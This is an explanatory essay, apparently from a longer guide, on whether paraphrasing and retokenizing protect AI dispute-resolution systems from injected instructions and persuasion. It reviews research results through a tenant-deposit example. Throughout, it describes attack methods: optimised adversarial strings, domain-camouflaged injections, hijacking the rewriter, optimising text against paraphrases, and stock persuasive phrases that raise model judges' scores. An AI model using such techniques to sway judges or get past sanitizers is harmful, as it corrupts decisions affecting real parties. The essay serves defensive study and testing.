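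Simply asking people to "remove any instructions" would also be hard on those who struggle to write. The tenant might delete her demand for the full deposit, believing it was the problem. The service would do better to show her the flagged passage and ask whether she meant it for the AI or as part of her case, pause the deadline while she answers, and accept a reply in her own language.

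## Does paraphrasing or retokenizing break an attack?

A detector has to separate honest submissions from hostile ones, and its errors harm honest parties. Paraphrasing avoids that step by having a separate model rewrite every submission in its own words, so the deciding model reads only the new version. Retokenization is a milder change that keeps the party's words but splits them into different tokens. Researchers first tried both on language models as defences against attack strings that a program finds by trial and error. Paraphrasing works well against those strings and retokenization moderately well. Neither reliably stops an instruction written in fluent prose, and paraphrasing also alters what every honest party wrote.

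### Why optimised strings are brittle

A search program builds an attack string by swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that work. It tests each string only as written, so it doesn't favour strings that would survive a small change. If the effect depends on one odd token following another, replacing either can destroy it. Ordinary language survives rewording better. "Return the whole deposit" and "give back the full deposit" share few words, yet a model treats them almost alike because it has learned from text that expresses the same idea in many ways. A paraphrase should therefore preserve a party's meaning while removing the attack string.

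Some strings depend on such oddities more than others. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) filtered out strings with special symbols, role markers or verdict words. The share of wrong answers that the attack got past one model judge fell from 30.4 to 1.4 per cent. On another judge it fell only from 98.3 to 94.5 per cent, because ordinary words also swayed that judge.

### The first tests

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested paraphrasing and retokenizing as defences on small chatbots. In the attack, a user asks for something harmful and adds a 20-token string that stops the chatbot from refusing. To paraphrase, GPT-3.5 reworded the whole message before the chatbot read it.

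| Chatbot | With the string | With the string, paraphrased | Without the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

*Share of harmful requests that the chatbot answered, from Jain and colleagues.*

On Vicuna and Guanaco, the paraphrase cancelled almost all of the string's effect. Alpaca rarely refused anything, so the paraphrase had no refusals to restore. The attack's success rate on Alpaca still fell slightly because GPT-3.5 sometimes declined to reword a harmful request, and Alpaca received the refusal instead. Jain and colleagues see this as a possible second benefit, since an attacker also has to get past the rewriter's safety training. In a dispute, though, such a refusal could remove evidence. If a tenant quotes her landlord's threats of violence and the rewriter refuses to repeat them, the deciding model receives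 the refusal instead of her statement.

Paraphrasing also lowered the chatbots' scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary requests, by about 10 per cent for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15 per cent for Guanaco. The researchers suspect that part of the drop came from a different error, in which GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a request instead of rewording it. If a tenant ended her statement with "Is he allowed to do that?", the rewriter could answer the question, and its legal opinion would be filed as her own words.

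### Splitting the words differently

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and joins pairs step by step, following a fixed list of common combinations. BPE-dropout skips a random share *p* of these joins, so the word "deposit" might become "dep" and "osit" in one run and "de", "pos" and "it" in the next. At *p* = 0 the tokens are the usual ones, and at *p* = 1 the model reads single characters. An optimised attack string no longer reaches the model as the tokens the search program chose. The model should still understand ordinary words, because training text is full of misspellings and odd fragments.

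Jain and colleagues got the best results with *p* at 0.4. The string's success rate fell from 79 to 52 per cent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 per cent on Guanaco. The defence did not help a third model, Falcon. On AlpacaEval, Vicuna's score fell from 54 to 48 and Guanaco's from 53 to 49.

Retokenization also made the chatbots' training to refuse harmful requests less effective. With no attack string, Vicuna answered 6 per cent of harmful requests when they were tokenized normally and 11 per cent when their tokens were broken up. Retokenization might similarly weaken training to ignore planted instructions, so an operator who combines the two should check that the model still ignores such instructions.

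An attacker can prepare for retokenization by building the string from single characters separated by spaces, which leaves the software nothing to split. This restriction made the search for a working string harder. Under dropout, the new strings worked 11 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 50 per cent on Guanaco, no better than the original ones.

Research on model judges, which is closer to adjudication, found the same trade-off. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks in which the author of a text tries to raise its score. They tried eight defences, not including paraphrasing. Retokenization reduced the attacks' success most, but it also caused a substantial loss of accuracy on honest texts. Asking a model whether a text contained an attack gave a better balance, though it required one more model call per text.

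An operator who uses a commercial model usually sends plain text and cannot choose the tokens, but inserting characters into the text has an effect similar to retokenizing. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers tested a form of spotlighting that puts a special token after every eight characters of untrusted text. They concluded that it works mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, and much less by telling the model where the text came from. They therefore expect it to fail in Chinese or Japanese, where one character can be a whole word. A service that takes submissions in several languages would get uneven protection from it.

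### From gibberish to fluent text

Google's team also tested paraphrasing against three automated attacks that plant instructions in an email. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it cut one attack's success rate from 98.2 per cent to zero and another's from 99.4 to 0.8 per cent. The third attack, TAP, uses a language model to keep rewriting the instruction in plain English, and its success rate fell only from 87.8 to 36.4 per cent. Fluency alone does not explain why TAP held up better, because the attack that fell to zero also produced readable English. The team saw no loss of quality when the model summarised ordinary emails. But statements of claim are usually complicated and detailed, and the team warned that its emails might not show how paraphrasing affects such texts.

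*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested attacks that contain no obvious command. Each is a paragraph that matches the professional style of the surrounding document and states the conclusion the attacker wants, such as an analyst's note that rates a risky fund as safe. In a dispute over a rental deposit, the equivalent would be a paragraph written in the style of an inventory clerk's report that finds the landlord's deductions unjustified.

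Pai ran 45 tasks, 15 of them legal, on short documents written for the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote each document in neutral language before the target model read it. Attack success fell from 14.4 to 4.4 per cent on Haiku itself, from 22.2 to 10.0 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.1 to 3.3 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. No other single defence in the test did as well across the three models. Llama also completed 87 per cent of its proper tasks, up from 75, because it stopped refusing to work on the documents. According to Pai, the attacks depend on an authoritative tone, which the rewriting removed while keeping the facts.

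### What happened on real documents

In *PARSE* (2026), Pai then repeated the comparison on real documents, and the benefit of paraphrasing disappeared. The 122 tasks used company filings, US federal regulations, medical and scientific abstracts, and software companies' reports on their own failures, each cut to at most 500 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a legitimate task for each document and a camouflaged attack to plant in it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then did the task under eight conditions:

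| Condition | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Sandwiching | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |
| PARSE with its analysis in one step | 32.8% | not measured |
| PARSE with rewriting chosen by subject area | 22.1% | not measured |

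*Results from Pai's* PARSE *study.*

The attack succeeded on 31 tasks without a defence and on 30 with paraphrasing. On the 25 legal documents, it succeeded six times without a defence and seven with paraphrasing. But paraphrasing prevented Haiku from completing about one in eleven of the legitimate tasks it could otherwise do. In one company report, a sentence gave the old and new sales figures and split the increase between organic growth and acquisitions. The paraphrase kept the growth and its two sources but dropped every number.

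Pai attributes the change to the documents. Real ones are longer and denser and mix facts with official language, so rewriting removes the facts along with the tone. The earlier result also rested on small numbers. On Haiku, the one target model that both studies used, paraphrasing had reduced successful attacks from 13 to 4 in 90 trials. Neither study is large enough to settle how much paraphrasing helps, and the second cannot rule out a small benefit. Still, an operator should not rely on the 55 to 84 per cent figures for real filings.

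Spotlighting did better than paraphrasing on both measures. That may not hold for every model, since spotlighting had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B in Pai's earlier tests.

### Rewriting with a check on the facts

PARSE is Pai's attempt to rewrite a document without losing its facts. It first identifies the subject area and scores how far the whole document contains recommendations, claims of authority or instructions, from 0 to 1. Documents that score below 0.5 get an ordinary paraphrase. The others go through four further steps:

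1. A model labels each sentence as factual, directive or a mixture, scores how likely it is to be an injection, and extracts a list of facts.
2. A stronger model rewrites the document. It neutralises sentences that score 0.6 or more, lightly rewords those between 0.3 and 0.6, and leaves the rest as they are. Every extracted fact has to appear in the result.
3. Another model checks that each fact is there. If one is missing, the rewriting runs once more with the missing facts named.
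4. The system returns the new text together with the scores, labels and facts, so that a person can see why each sentence changed.

With this pipeline the attack succeeded 19 times in 122. To test whether that could be luck, Pai looked only at the tasks where the outcome differed between PARSE and no defence. If PARSE had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, like tosses of a fair coin. When *n* outcomes change and *c* of them favour the attacker, the probability of a result at least this good for the defence is

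p = (1 / 2ⁿ) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, c)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Pai reports a *p* of 0.014. Working backwards, that fits 26 changed outcomes: PARSE stopped 19 attacks that had worked, and 7 that had failed now succeeded. Some of those seven may be random variation in Haiku's answers.

PARSE's *p* of 0.014 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if Pai had made only one comparison, but he made seven. If all seven defences were useless and the tests were independent, at least one would pass by luck about 30 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). The standard correction divides 0.05 by seven, which lowers the threshold to 0.0071. Only Llama Guard 4 meets it, but Haiku completed fewer than two-thirds of the legitimate tasks with that defence in place.

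The study has other weaknesses, most of which Pai lists. He is the only author, and no person checked the attacks or tasks that Claude wrote. Haiku was both the model under attack and the judge of whether the attack worked. The 25 legal documents are regulations, which no party wrote to win a case. PARSE's careful rewriting used a stronger model than the plain paraphrase did, so part of its advantage may come from the model rather than the fact checks.

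PARSE itself uses ordinary paraphrasing. Its first score sent 72 of the 122 documents to that defence, which had shown no benefit, and Pai did not keep the records needed to compare these documents with the other 50. For a dispute service, the practical comparison is with spotlighting, which let through 23 attacks to PARSE's 19 but needed no extra model calls and did not change what the party wrote.

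### The deposit statement, rewritten

A careful, neutral paraphrase of the tenant's statement might read like this:

> The tenant paid a deposit of 1,200 euros and requests its full return. She states that she cleaned the whole flat before leaving. She acknowledges she may have caused minor damage to the hallway wall while moving furniture, and notes that the wall already showed some wear. The landlord did not inspect the flat until she raised a concern about damp, and he then reported damage to the wall. She is in financial difficulty and needs the money for rent.

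Every sentence has a basis in what she wrote, and a clerk comparing the two might approve it. These are the changes:

| What she wrote | Rewritten as | What went missing |
|---|---|---|
| "scuffed the hallway wall a bit" | "caused minor damage" | The difference between a mark and damage, which decides who pays |
| "I'm not sure" | (left out) | Half of her doubt, since only "may" remains |
| "marks on it when I moved in" | "already showed some wear" | The date, which an inventory could confirm |
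| "never came to look at the place once in three years" | "did not inspect the flat" | How long he had stayed away |
| "complained to the council" | "raised a concern" | An outside record, and his possible motive |
| "isn't it funny", "all of a sudden" | "subsequently" | Her accusation that the claim is payback |
| "can't make next month's rent" | "needs the money for rent" | The deadline |

The landlord's orderly statement would lose much less, so the same neutral procedure harms the tenant more, and she may not recognise the result as her own account.

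PARSE's fact check would probably catch some of these losses, such as the three years and the complaint to the council. But the tenant's statement contains hardly any instructions, so PARSE might well send it, based on its first score, to the ordinary paraphrase, which has no fact check. A statement full of demands would go through the full process, which is more careful and leaves harmless sentences exactly as the party wrote them. An operator could avoid this difference in treatment by sending every statement through the full process.

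The check also has a gap, because it tests whether a fact is present but has no separate step for how sure the party was. If the first model records "the tenant scuffed the hallway wall" as a fact, the pipeline then ensures that an admission she never made reaches the deciding model.

### Attacking the rewriter

Paraphrasing passes the hostile text through another language model first, and Jain and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit that model. The attacker finds a string that works on the target model, then searches for a second text that makes the rewriter output the first string word for word. When Llama 2 was the rewriter, it reproduced all ten tokens of the string. The researchers had full access to the rewriter's internals and expect the attack to be much harder without it. A service that uses a published model for rewriting gives every party that access.

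An attacker can also address instructions to the rewriter in plain language. Google's team notes that less powerful rewriters may lose more of a text's detail, and they may also be easier to hijack, so the cheapest available model is a poor choice for this job. Stronger models can fail too. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an attack got through a sanitizer built on GPT-4o that was meant to remove anything that looked like an instruction. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a defence that deliberately lets a model follow whatever instructions a text contains, in order to expose them. Its developers tried to disable it, for example with planted text telling the sanitizing model to stay inactive, and report that it still worked, though they were testing their own defence.

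A hijacked rewriter could drop the painter's invoice or strengthen the tenant's admission, and the change would be hard to notice because the deciding model receives only the rewritten text. The operator can limit this risk by rewriting each party's submission in a separate call, as with isolated readers, and by keeping the originals for comparison.

Fixed rules avoid the problem because ordinary software cannot be persuaded by the text it filters. *SPILLWAY* (2026) proposes a rule-based sanitizer for AI agents that removes imitation system messages, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed. These rules could remove legitimate parts of a disputant's submission. When a clause addresses the agent, the software deletes everything from there to the end of the text, so a self-represented tenant who opens by addressing the AI could lose her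 whole statement. A tenant who asks for her refund to go to a new account could lose that request too.

### Instructions that survive a faithful rewrite

Jain and colleagues wanted the rewriter to preserve natural instructions and garble only the optimised string. In their tests, the natural instruction was the user's own request, which the chatbot was supposed to read. In a dispute, a party can write the attack as a natural instruction, and a rewriter that preserves meaning well will preserve the attack too.

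The operator can instead ask for rewriting that turns commands into reports. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents that rewrites tool descriptions this way, replacing orders and false urgency with neutral statements of what each tool does. Applied to a submission, "disregard the photographs" would become "the tenant asks the decision-maker to disregard the photographs". This suits a dispute well because the request stays on the record as a request, but the rewriter can only change commands it recognises.

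A camouflaged attack contains no recognisable command. Pai points out that a party could word an instruction so that PARSE's first model lists it as a fact. The pipeline would then preserve it, and would try again if the rewriting dropped it, just as it would for an honest party's figures. He did not test how often this works.

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) found that manipulation through fluent wording mostly survived paraphrasing. The researchers had a model reword spam, abusive comments and false news, while trying to keep the meaning, until another model classified them as harmless. They then paraphrased the successful texts. In 12 of 20 combinations of attack, model and task, paraphrasing undid 10 per cent of the successes or fewer, and it never undid more than 40 per cent. It did worst on abusive language. The researchers think this is because models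 tend to soften hateful text when they rewrite it, which is what the attacker wanted. Similarly, a model that politely rephrased a landlord's threatening messages would help the landlord. Persuasion that relies on reasons and emphasis, with nothing hidden in the wording, is even harder to remove.

### Writing for the rewriter

An attacker who expects a paraphrase can include it in the search. Instead of looking for text *x* that works as written, the program looks for text that works on average after rewriting:

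maximise (1/K) × [s(P₁(x)) + s(P₂(x)) + … + s(P_K(x))]

Here P₁ to P_K are different paraphrases of the text, and *s* measures how far the deciding model moves towards the answer the attacker wants. Randomizing the paraphrase does not prevent this attack, because the attacker needs only text that still works after most of the likely paraphrases. The search now discards brittle strings, so the ones it keeps are not as easy to break as the original strings were.

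*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tests this idea on a related problem, in which attackers try to make a search system retrieve a document they planted. Paraphrasing the user's question before the search typically reduced the attack's success by less than 10 per cent. The attackers recovered the loss on all 11 datasets by optimising their text against several paraphrases of each question. The defenders paraphrased the question and not the hostile document, so the result shows that optimising against paraphrases works, but not how well it would work if the submission itself were rewritten.

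Knowing the defence helped attackers less in *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (2026), which studies attacks that use emphasis and suggested connections instead of orders. A defence that removes these cues by fixed rules held the attack success rate to 15.3 per cent. Attackers who knew the rules used connecting phrases outside the defence's word list and raised the rate to 23.6 per cent, which was still far below the rate without a defence.

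Pai's attackers did not know about PARSE, and he does not recommend relying on it alone where attackers might know about it. He also describes an easy way around it, which is to word the attack so mildly that the first score sends it to the ordinary paraphrase. To search for a better attack, a party could run their own copy of the whole pipeline. Pai estimates that it costs about one US cent per document, so 800 trial rewrites, the number allowed for the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, would add about eight dollars to the attacker's costs.

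## Which kinds of persuasion survive a faithful paraphrase?

Paraphrasing works well against optimised strings and poorly against fluent text that argues for an outcome. A short argument explains why:

1. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a submission.
2. Some persuasive devices are part of that meaning.
3. A faithful paraphrase therefore keeps those devices.

Premise 1 is true by definition, but real rewriters only approximate it. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told models to rewrite consumer complaints while preserving every fact, then had two other models audit a sample. One auditor found that 3.3 per cent of the sampled rewrites contained a change that could affect the outcome, and the other found 11.7 per cent. Such a change may remove a persuasive device, but it also removes information, as when Pai's rewriter dropped a company's sales figures.

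Premise 2 has a gap, because a neutral paraphrase usually attributes each claim to the party ("the landlord states that..."), which keeps the claim but changes who is speaking. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which models followed an opinion more readily when it was stated in the first person than in the third. Attribution might therefore weaken a persuasive device even when the paraphrase keeps it.

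The argument also doesn't account for any persuasiveness the rewriter adds. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve people's arguments. The models shortened them, and the results scored higher for persuasion and coherence. An operator would ask for a neutral rewrite instead, but a rewriter that improved the text anyway would strengthen a party's case with no effort from the party.

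### Sorting the devices

A persuasive device depends on wording if a rewriter can remove it without changing what the party claims about the dispute. Otherwise, it depends on content.

| Device | Example from the deposit dispute | Depends on | After a faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "isn't it funny" | Mostly wording | Mostly gone |
| Fluency | The landlord's tidy sentences | Wording | Both sides get the rewriter's style |
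| Flattery | "A fair system like you will see..." (invented) | Wording | Gone, if the rewriter leaves it out |
| Stated certainty | "was in good condition" against "may have scuffed" | Content | Kept |
| Presupposition | "the remaining 350 euros" | Content | Kept, though a rewriter can state it openly |
| Selection of facts | The landlord omits the three years without a visit | Content | Kept |
| Order of points | The tenant mentions the cleaning before the wall | Content | Kept, unless the rewriter rearranges |
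| Claimed expertise or consensus | "An independent inspector confirmed..." (invented) | Content | Kept as a reported claim |
| Anchoring figure | "I have deducted 850 euros" | Content | Kept |
| Hardship | "I can't make next month's rent" | Content | Kept |

A presupposition is something a writer takes for granted without asserting it. Someone who writes "the remaining 350 euros" takes for granted that the landlord may keep the other 850. An anchoring figure is a number that pulls later estimates towards it. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) cites work by Echterhoff and colleagues that found anchoring in language models' decisions too.

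Flattery has a meaning, but it is about the reader rather than the wall, so a paraphrase can omit it without hurting the party's case. The tenant's certainty is part of what they admit about the wall, even though it may look like tone. Sarcasm is partly wording and partly content, because the tenant's "isn't it funny" is also an accusation.

Paraphrasing does not even remove tone consistently. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that models rewriting personal stories cut first-person pronouns and made the text more formal, and that informal stories changed more than formal ones. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third.

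### Stock phrases that raise a score

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested persuasive phrases on a task where they should have no effect. They took questions from six sets of mathematics problems, had GPT-4o write solutions containing errors, and had people check the results. Then they added phrases of seven kinds to the solutions and asked 14 models to score them from 0 to 5. The table covers the four models they report in most detail, which with six problem sets gives 24 combinations for each technique:

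| Technique | What the phrase does | Combinations where scores rose | Average rise in those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Refers to the judge's past assessments | 22 | 3.55% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
| Reciprocity | Stresses the writer's effort and hopes for a return | 23 | 2.34% |
| Identity | Tells the judge that its role fits with the solution | 20 | 2.33% |
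| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

*Results from Hwang and colleagues.*

The largest average rise, 8 per cent, came from references to past assessments, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean score on one problem set from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two techniques raised another model's scores by up to 10.6 per cent.

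The averages in the table leave out the combinations where a phrase lowered the score or left it unchanged, so they overstate the gain a party could expect. On GPT-4o, scores rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and problem set and fell in the other 28. Adding a claim that most people agreed lowered scores on all six sets.

No one has tested paraphrased versions of these phrases, but the sorting suggests which would survive. Consistency and authority, the two techniques with the largest average rise, make claims that a rewriter would have to keep. For example, a faithful paraphrase could read, "The tenant states that this service has decided similar cases in her favour." The rewriter would remove flattery and appeals to the judge's identity, but keep appeals to pity, which had the least effect in these tests.

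Hwang and colleagues also tried two changes to the judge's prompt. Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency, but not of reciprocity or identity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make things worse, because it repeated the persuasive phrases in its reasoning. They tested both changes on one model and one problem set, where no technique had raised scores by as much as 2 per cent, so there was little effect to remove.

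The judges are old models, none newer than GPT-4.1 mini. Mathematics also differs from a dispute because a solution is right or wrong regardless of what an expert thinks. In the deposit dispute, a real inspector's opinion would be evidence.

### Certainty, sources and "we"

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. Seo and colleagues asked 14 openly available models 42,608 factual questions with short answers that software could check. They asked each question on its own, with a user's correct opinion, and with an incorrect one, and phrased the opinion in 21 ways.

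Averaged across topics, a wrong opinion made the models abandon a correct answer 19.5 per cent of the time. The most damaging phrasing presented the opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It cut average accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent, while attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut it by 16 points. The researchers acknowledge that the "we" result may be partly an artefact, because the question can read as a request to continue a scene. Stated confidence also mattered, and "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive phrasing.

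A faithful paraphrase keeps both a party's claim to expertise and its appeal to an outside authority. Whether a user claimed to be an expert or a novice made little difference. Citing an outside authority worked better in both this study and that of Hwang and colleagues, so a party would gain more from "an inspector confirmed it" than from "I know about walls".

The models were also easier to sway on hard questions. When told a wrong answer, they gave up a correct one 47 per cent of the time on science questions that none of three reference models could answer, compared with 11 per cent on the easiest questions. A model has no knowledge of its own about the tenant's hallway, so a dispute probably resembles the hard questions more than the easy ones.

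Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, isolated the effect of certainty by adding one sentence to a question, such as "It is certainly the case" or "It might not be the case". The sentence contained no evidence. They tested six models on moral dilemmas, debate topics and comparisons between two answers, and calculated

S = log₁₀ [P(A | nudge towards A) / P(A | nudge away from A)]

where A is one of the two possible answers. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) A score of 0 means that the nudge had no effect, and 0.3 means that the model chose A about twice as often when nudged towards it. On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or roughly 1.3 and 3.3 times as often. Scores generally rose with certainty, and most consistently when the nudge was a command, as in "Consider that OP is certainly the asshole."

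A rewriter can turn a command into a report, which might remove part of the command's effect. But it has to keep how certain each party sounds, because a witness's certainty can be evidence. In a dispute over a wall, for example, the landlord may say flatly that it was in good condition, while the tenant admits she isn't sure what she did. If a model gives too much weight to confidence, a faithful paraphrase preserves the advantage of the party who hedges less, even if the other party hedges out of honesty.

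Telling the models not to be sycophantic didn't work reliably, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić did better by having the model answer a fixed series of questions before deciding, including what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. On the debate topics, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for the most certain nudges from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to disagree with the user, and the questions made it disagree more. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet still changed its answers when given actual evidence.

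### Better advocates, same facts

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied how two opposing sides persuade the same model. They used 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each case had at least one dissenting judge, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. One model summarised the facts. Four others (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), chosen because they differ in how well they argue, then wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, 1,200 arguments in total.

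In each trial, 20 judge configurations read the same facts with one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Because the advocates appeared at random on either side, each should win half the time before a judge that ignores the quality of argument. For two advocates who meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The measure p is how far the stronger advocate's win rate exceeds one half, so if one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 0.25. It runs from 0, where both win equally often, to 0.5, where one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the stronger advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of trials on average. In the most uneven pairs, the stronger advocate won 63 to 90 per cent.

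| Judge | Average persuadability | Stronger advocate's wins, most uneven pair | Outcome changed when the order changed | Outcome changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.10 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.11 | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
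| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*Selected results from Suttle and Lillis, for advocates who saw only the facts. The three large closed models are at their higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns.*

GPT-5 nano has the lowest persuadability in the table, but its outcomes changed in 58 per cent of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties. It also changed its view in 82 per cent of trials after reading only an argument for the other side. It seems it could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, so the better advocate gained little. An operator who chose a judge solely for low persuadability might pick this model.

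Paraphrasing does not change which party's submission the AI reads first. An operator can run each case in both orders and send it to a person if the outcomes differ. A faithful paraphrase also normally keeps the order of points within a submission, and the opening may matter most. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that models simulating jurors held on to early impressions, and that emotional statements by a defendant could help or hurt.

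Suttle and Lillis tested whether the better advocates won through legal content or rhetorical form. They gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should help the weaker advocates catch up if content decides the outcome. Average persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They then had each of two advocate models argue against a copy of itself, with only one side receiving the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, between 51 and 68 per cent of the time. These eight results are not independent, because they share the same cases and advocates.

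Persuadability was also generally higher in the American cases than in the Irish ones, although the difference was significant in only 13 of 40 set-ups. Models probably know more American law, so this too suggests that legal content matters. Suttle and Lillis conclude that content plays some part, but they cannot say how much.

Other features of content had small or mixed effects. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, at their lower reasoning settings, favoured the side that made fewer points, while all four Qwen models favoured the side that made more. Submissions that relied mainly on the text of a law did better than those that relied on its purpose, but this may be because advocates turn to purpose when the text is unfavourable.

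Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on 100, barely more often than chance would predict. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently rated GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest, so the models respond to something that the graduates did not value.

### Why zero persuadability is not the aim

A judge that ignores both parties or tosses a coin would score 0 on the measure, but neither would give a fair hearing. Suttle and Lillis start from the legal principle that a decision-maker must hear both sides, which makes sense only if what it hears can change its mind. They do not propose a correct value, and they regard the acceptable amount as a political question about how a justice system treats people who argue less well.

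A model that resisted every claim would also make less accurate decisions. In Seo and colleagues' study, the models corrected 53 per cent of their wrong answers, averaged across topics, when the user suggested the right one. The parties to a dispute hold nearly all the information, so a model that never accepted their claims would have little basis for a decision.

The aim is a model that responds strongly to facts and weakly to form. Priest measured both responses, using a model to edit complaints so that the facts became stronger or weaker while the style stayed the same. The three systems tested responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to these edits than to changes of style. A dispute service can test its own system the same way and require any defence to reduce the response to form without reducing the response to facts.

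### What happened when researchers rewrote the text

No published experiment seems to have rewritten both sides' arguments in a dispute neutrally and measured the verdict again, though two studies come close.

Chen and Eger had GPT-4o rephrase arguments to make them more or less emotional while keeping their meaning. Crowdworkers rated the similarity of content at 4.5 out of 5. People then compared each version with another argument on the same side of the topic, across 250 sets in English and German. In more than half of the cases, changing the emotion did not change which argument they found more convincing. Where it did, stronger emotion helped more often than it hurt. Eleven language models showed broadly the same pattern. Removing emotion from a submission would therefore often leave its persuasive effect unchanged. However, the arguments came from public debates, so the finding may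 not apply to factual disputes, such as who damaged a wall.

Priest's study is closer to a dispute service because its models decide what a company should do about a complaint to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It originally aimed to test whether the decision depends on how educated, old or well-off the writer sounds. To reduce any such effect, a model rewrote 500 complaints, each written in 36 styles, into one plain, neutral and polite style with events in chronological order.

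With GPT-4o mini as the decider, the rewriting reduced the gap between education groups by 94 per cent and the gap between social classes by 87 per cent. The original gaps were small: in the tests on new complaints, no group was more than half a percentage point more likely than its counterpart to receive money. The rewriting also kept the model's sensitivity to facts, calculated as

retention = (response to stronger facts − response to weaker facts, after rewriting) / (the same difference before rewriting)

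which came to between 96 and 102 per cent. With Jev, a model that returns a probability for each outcome, the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps. It also did not make individual decisions steadier. Before any rewriting, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time.

These results support the sorting for persuasive devices that depend on wording, at least on GPT-4o mini. They do not test those that depend on content, because the writers were not trying to manipulate anyone and no opponent replied.

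### A test that would settle the question

Suttle and Lillis have published their arguments and code, so someone could run all 1,200 arguments through a neutral rewriter and measure persuadability again. If DeepSeek-chat's average fell from 0.19 to 0.05, most of the better advocates' advantage would have come from wording, whereas an average still near 0.19 would mean it came from content that a paraphrase keeps.

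To find out which devices survive, testers would need to add them one at a time. They could write a plain statement for each side of a few hundred disputes, then make versions that differ in a single device, such as an invented expert or a more confident tone. The deciding model would read each version as written and after a paraphrase, next to the same opposing statement and in both orders. The share of a device that survives is

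survival = shift in the award after paraphrase / shift in the award before paraphrase

If citing an invented inspector raises the tenant's average award by 60 euros in the original wording and by 45 euros after the paraphrase, 75 per cent of the effect has survived.

The test would need controls like those in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which describes edits that alter only the surface of a sentence. A model from another family checks that the facts and scope are identical, and people, not models, decide which way a change should move the result. For the confident version of a statement, the checker would have to allow a change in certainty but nothing else.

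*JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models and found that rewording the request changed verdicts on all four of its tasks, compared with how often each model agreed with itself on repeated runs. The dispute test needs the same baseline, or it would mistake random variation for persuasion. Suppose repeated runs on one dispute give awards with a standard deviation of 100 euros, and testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 20 euros. They need about

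n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (100 / 20)² ≈ 392

runs of each version. The test should also include writers who know that a paraphrase is coming and can choose devices that depend on content.

### The deposit statements, sorted

The last section's neutral paraphrase of the tenant's statement removed her sarcasm and, by mistake, half of her doubt about the wall. It kept her hardship, the order of her points and the sequence of events, so a reader can still suspect that the landlord had a motive.

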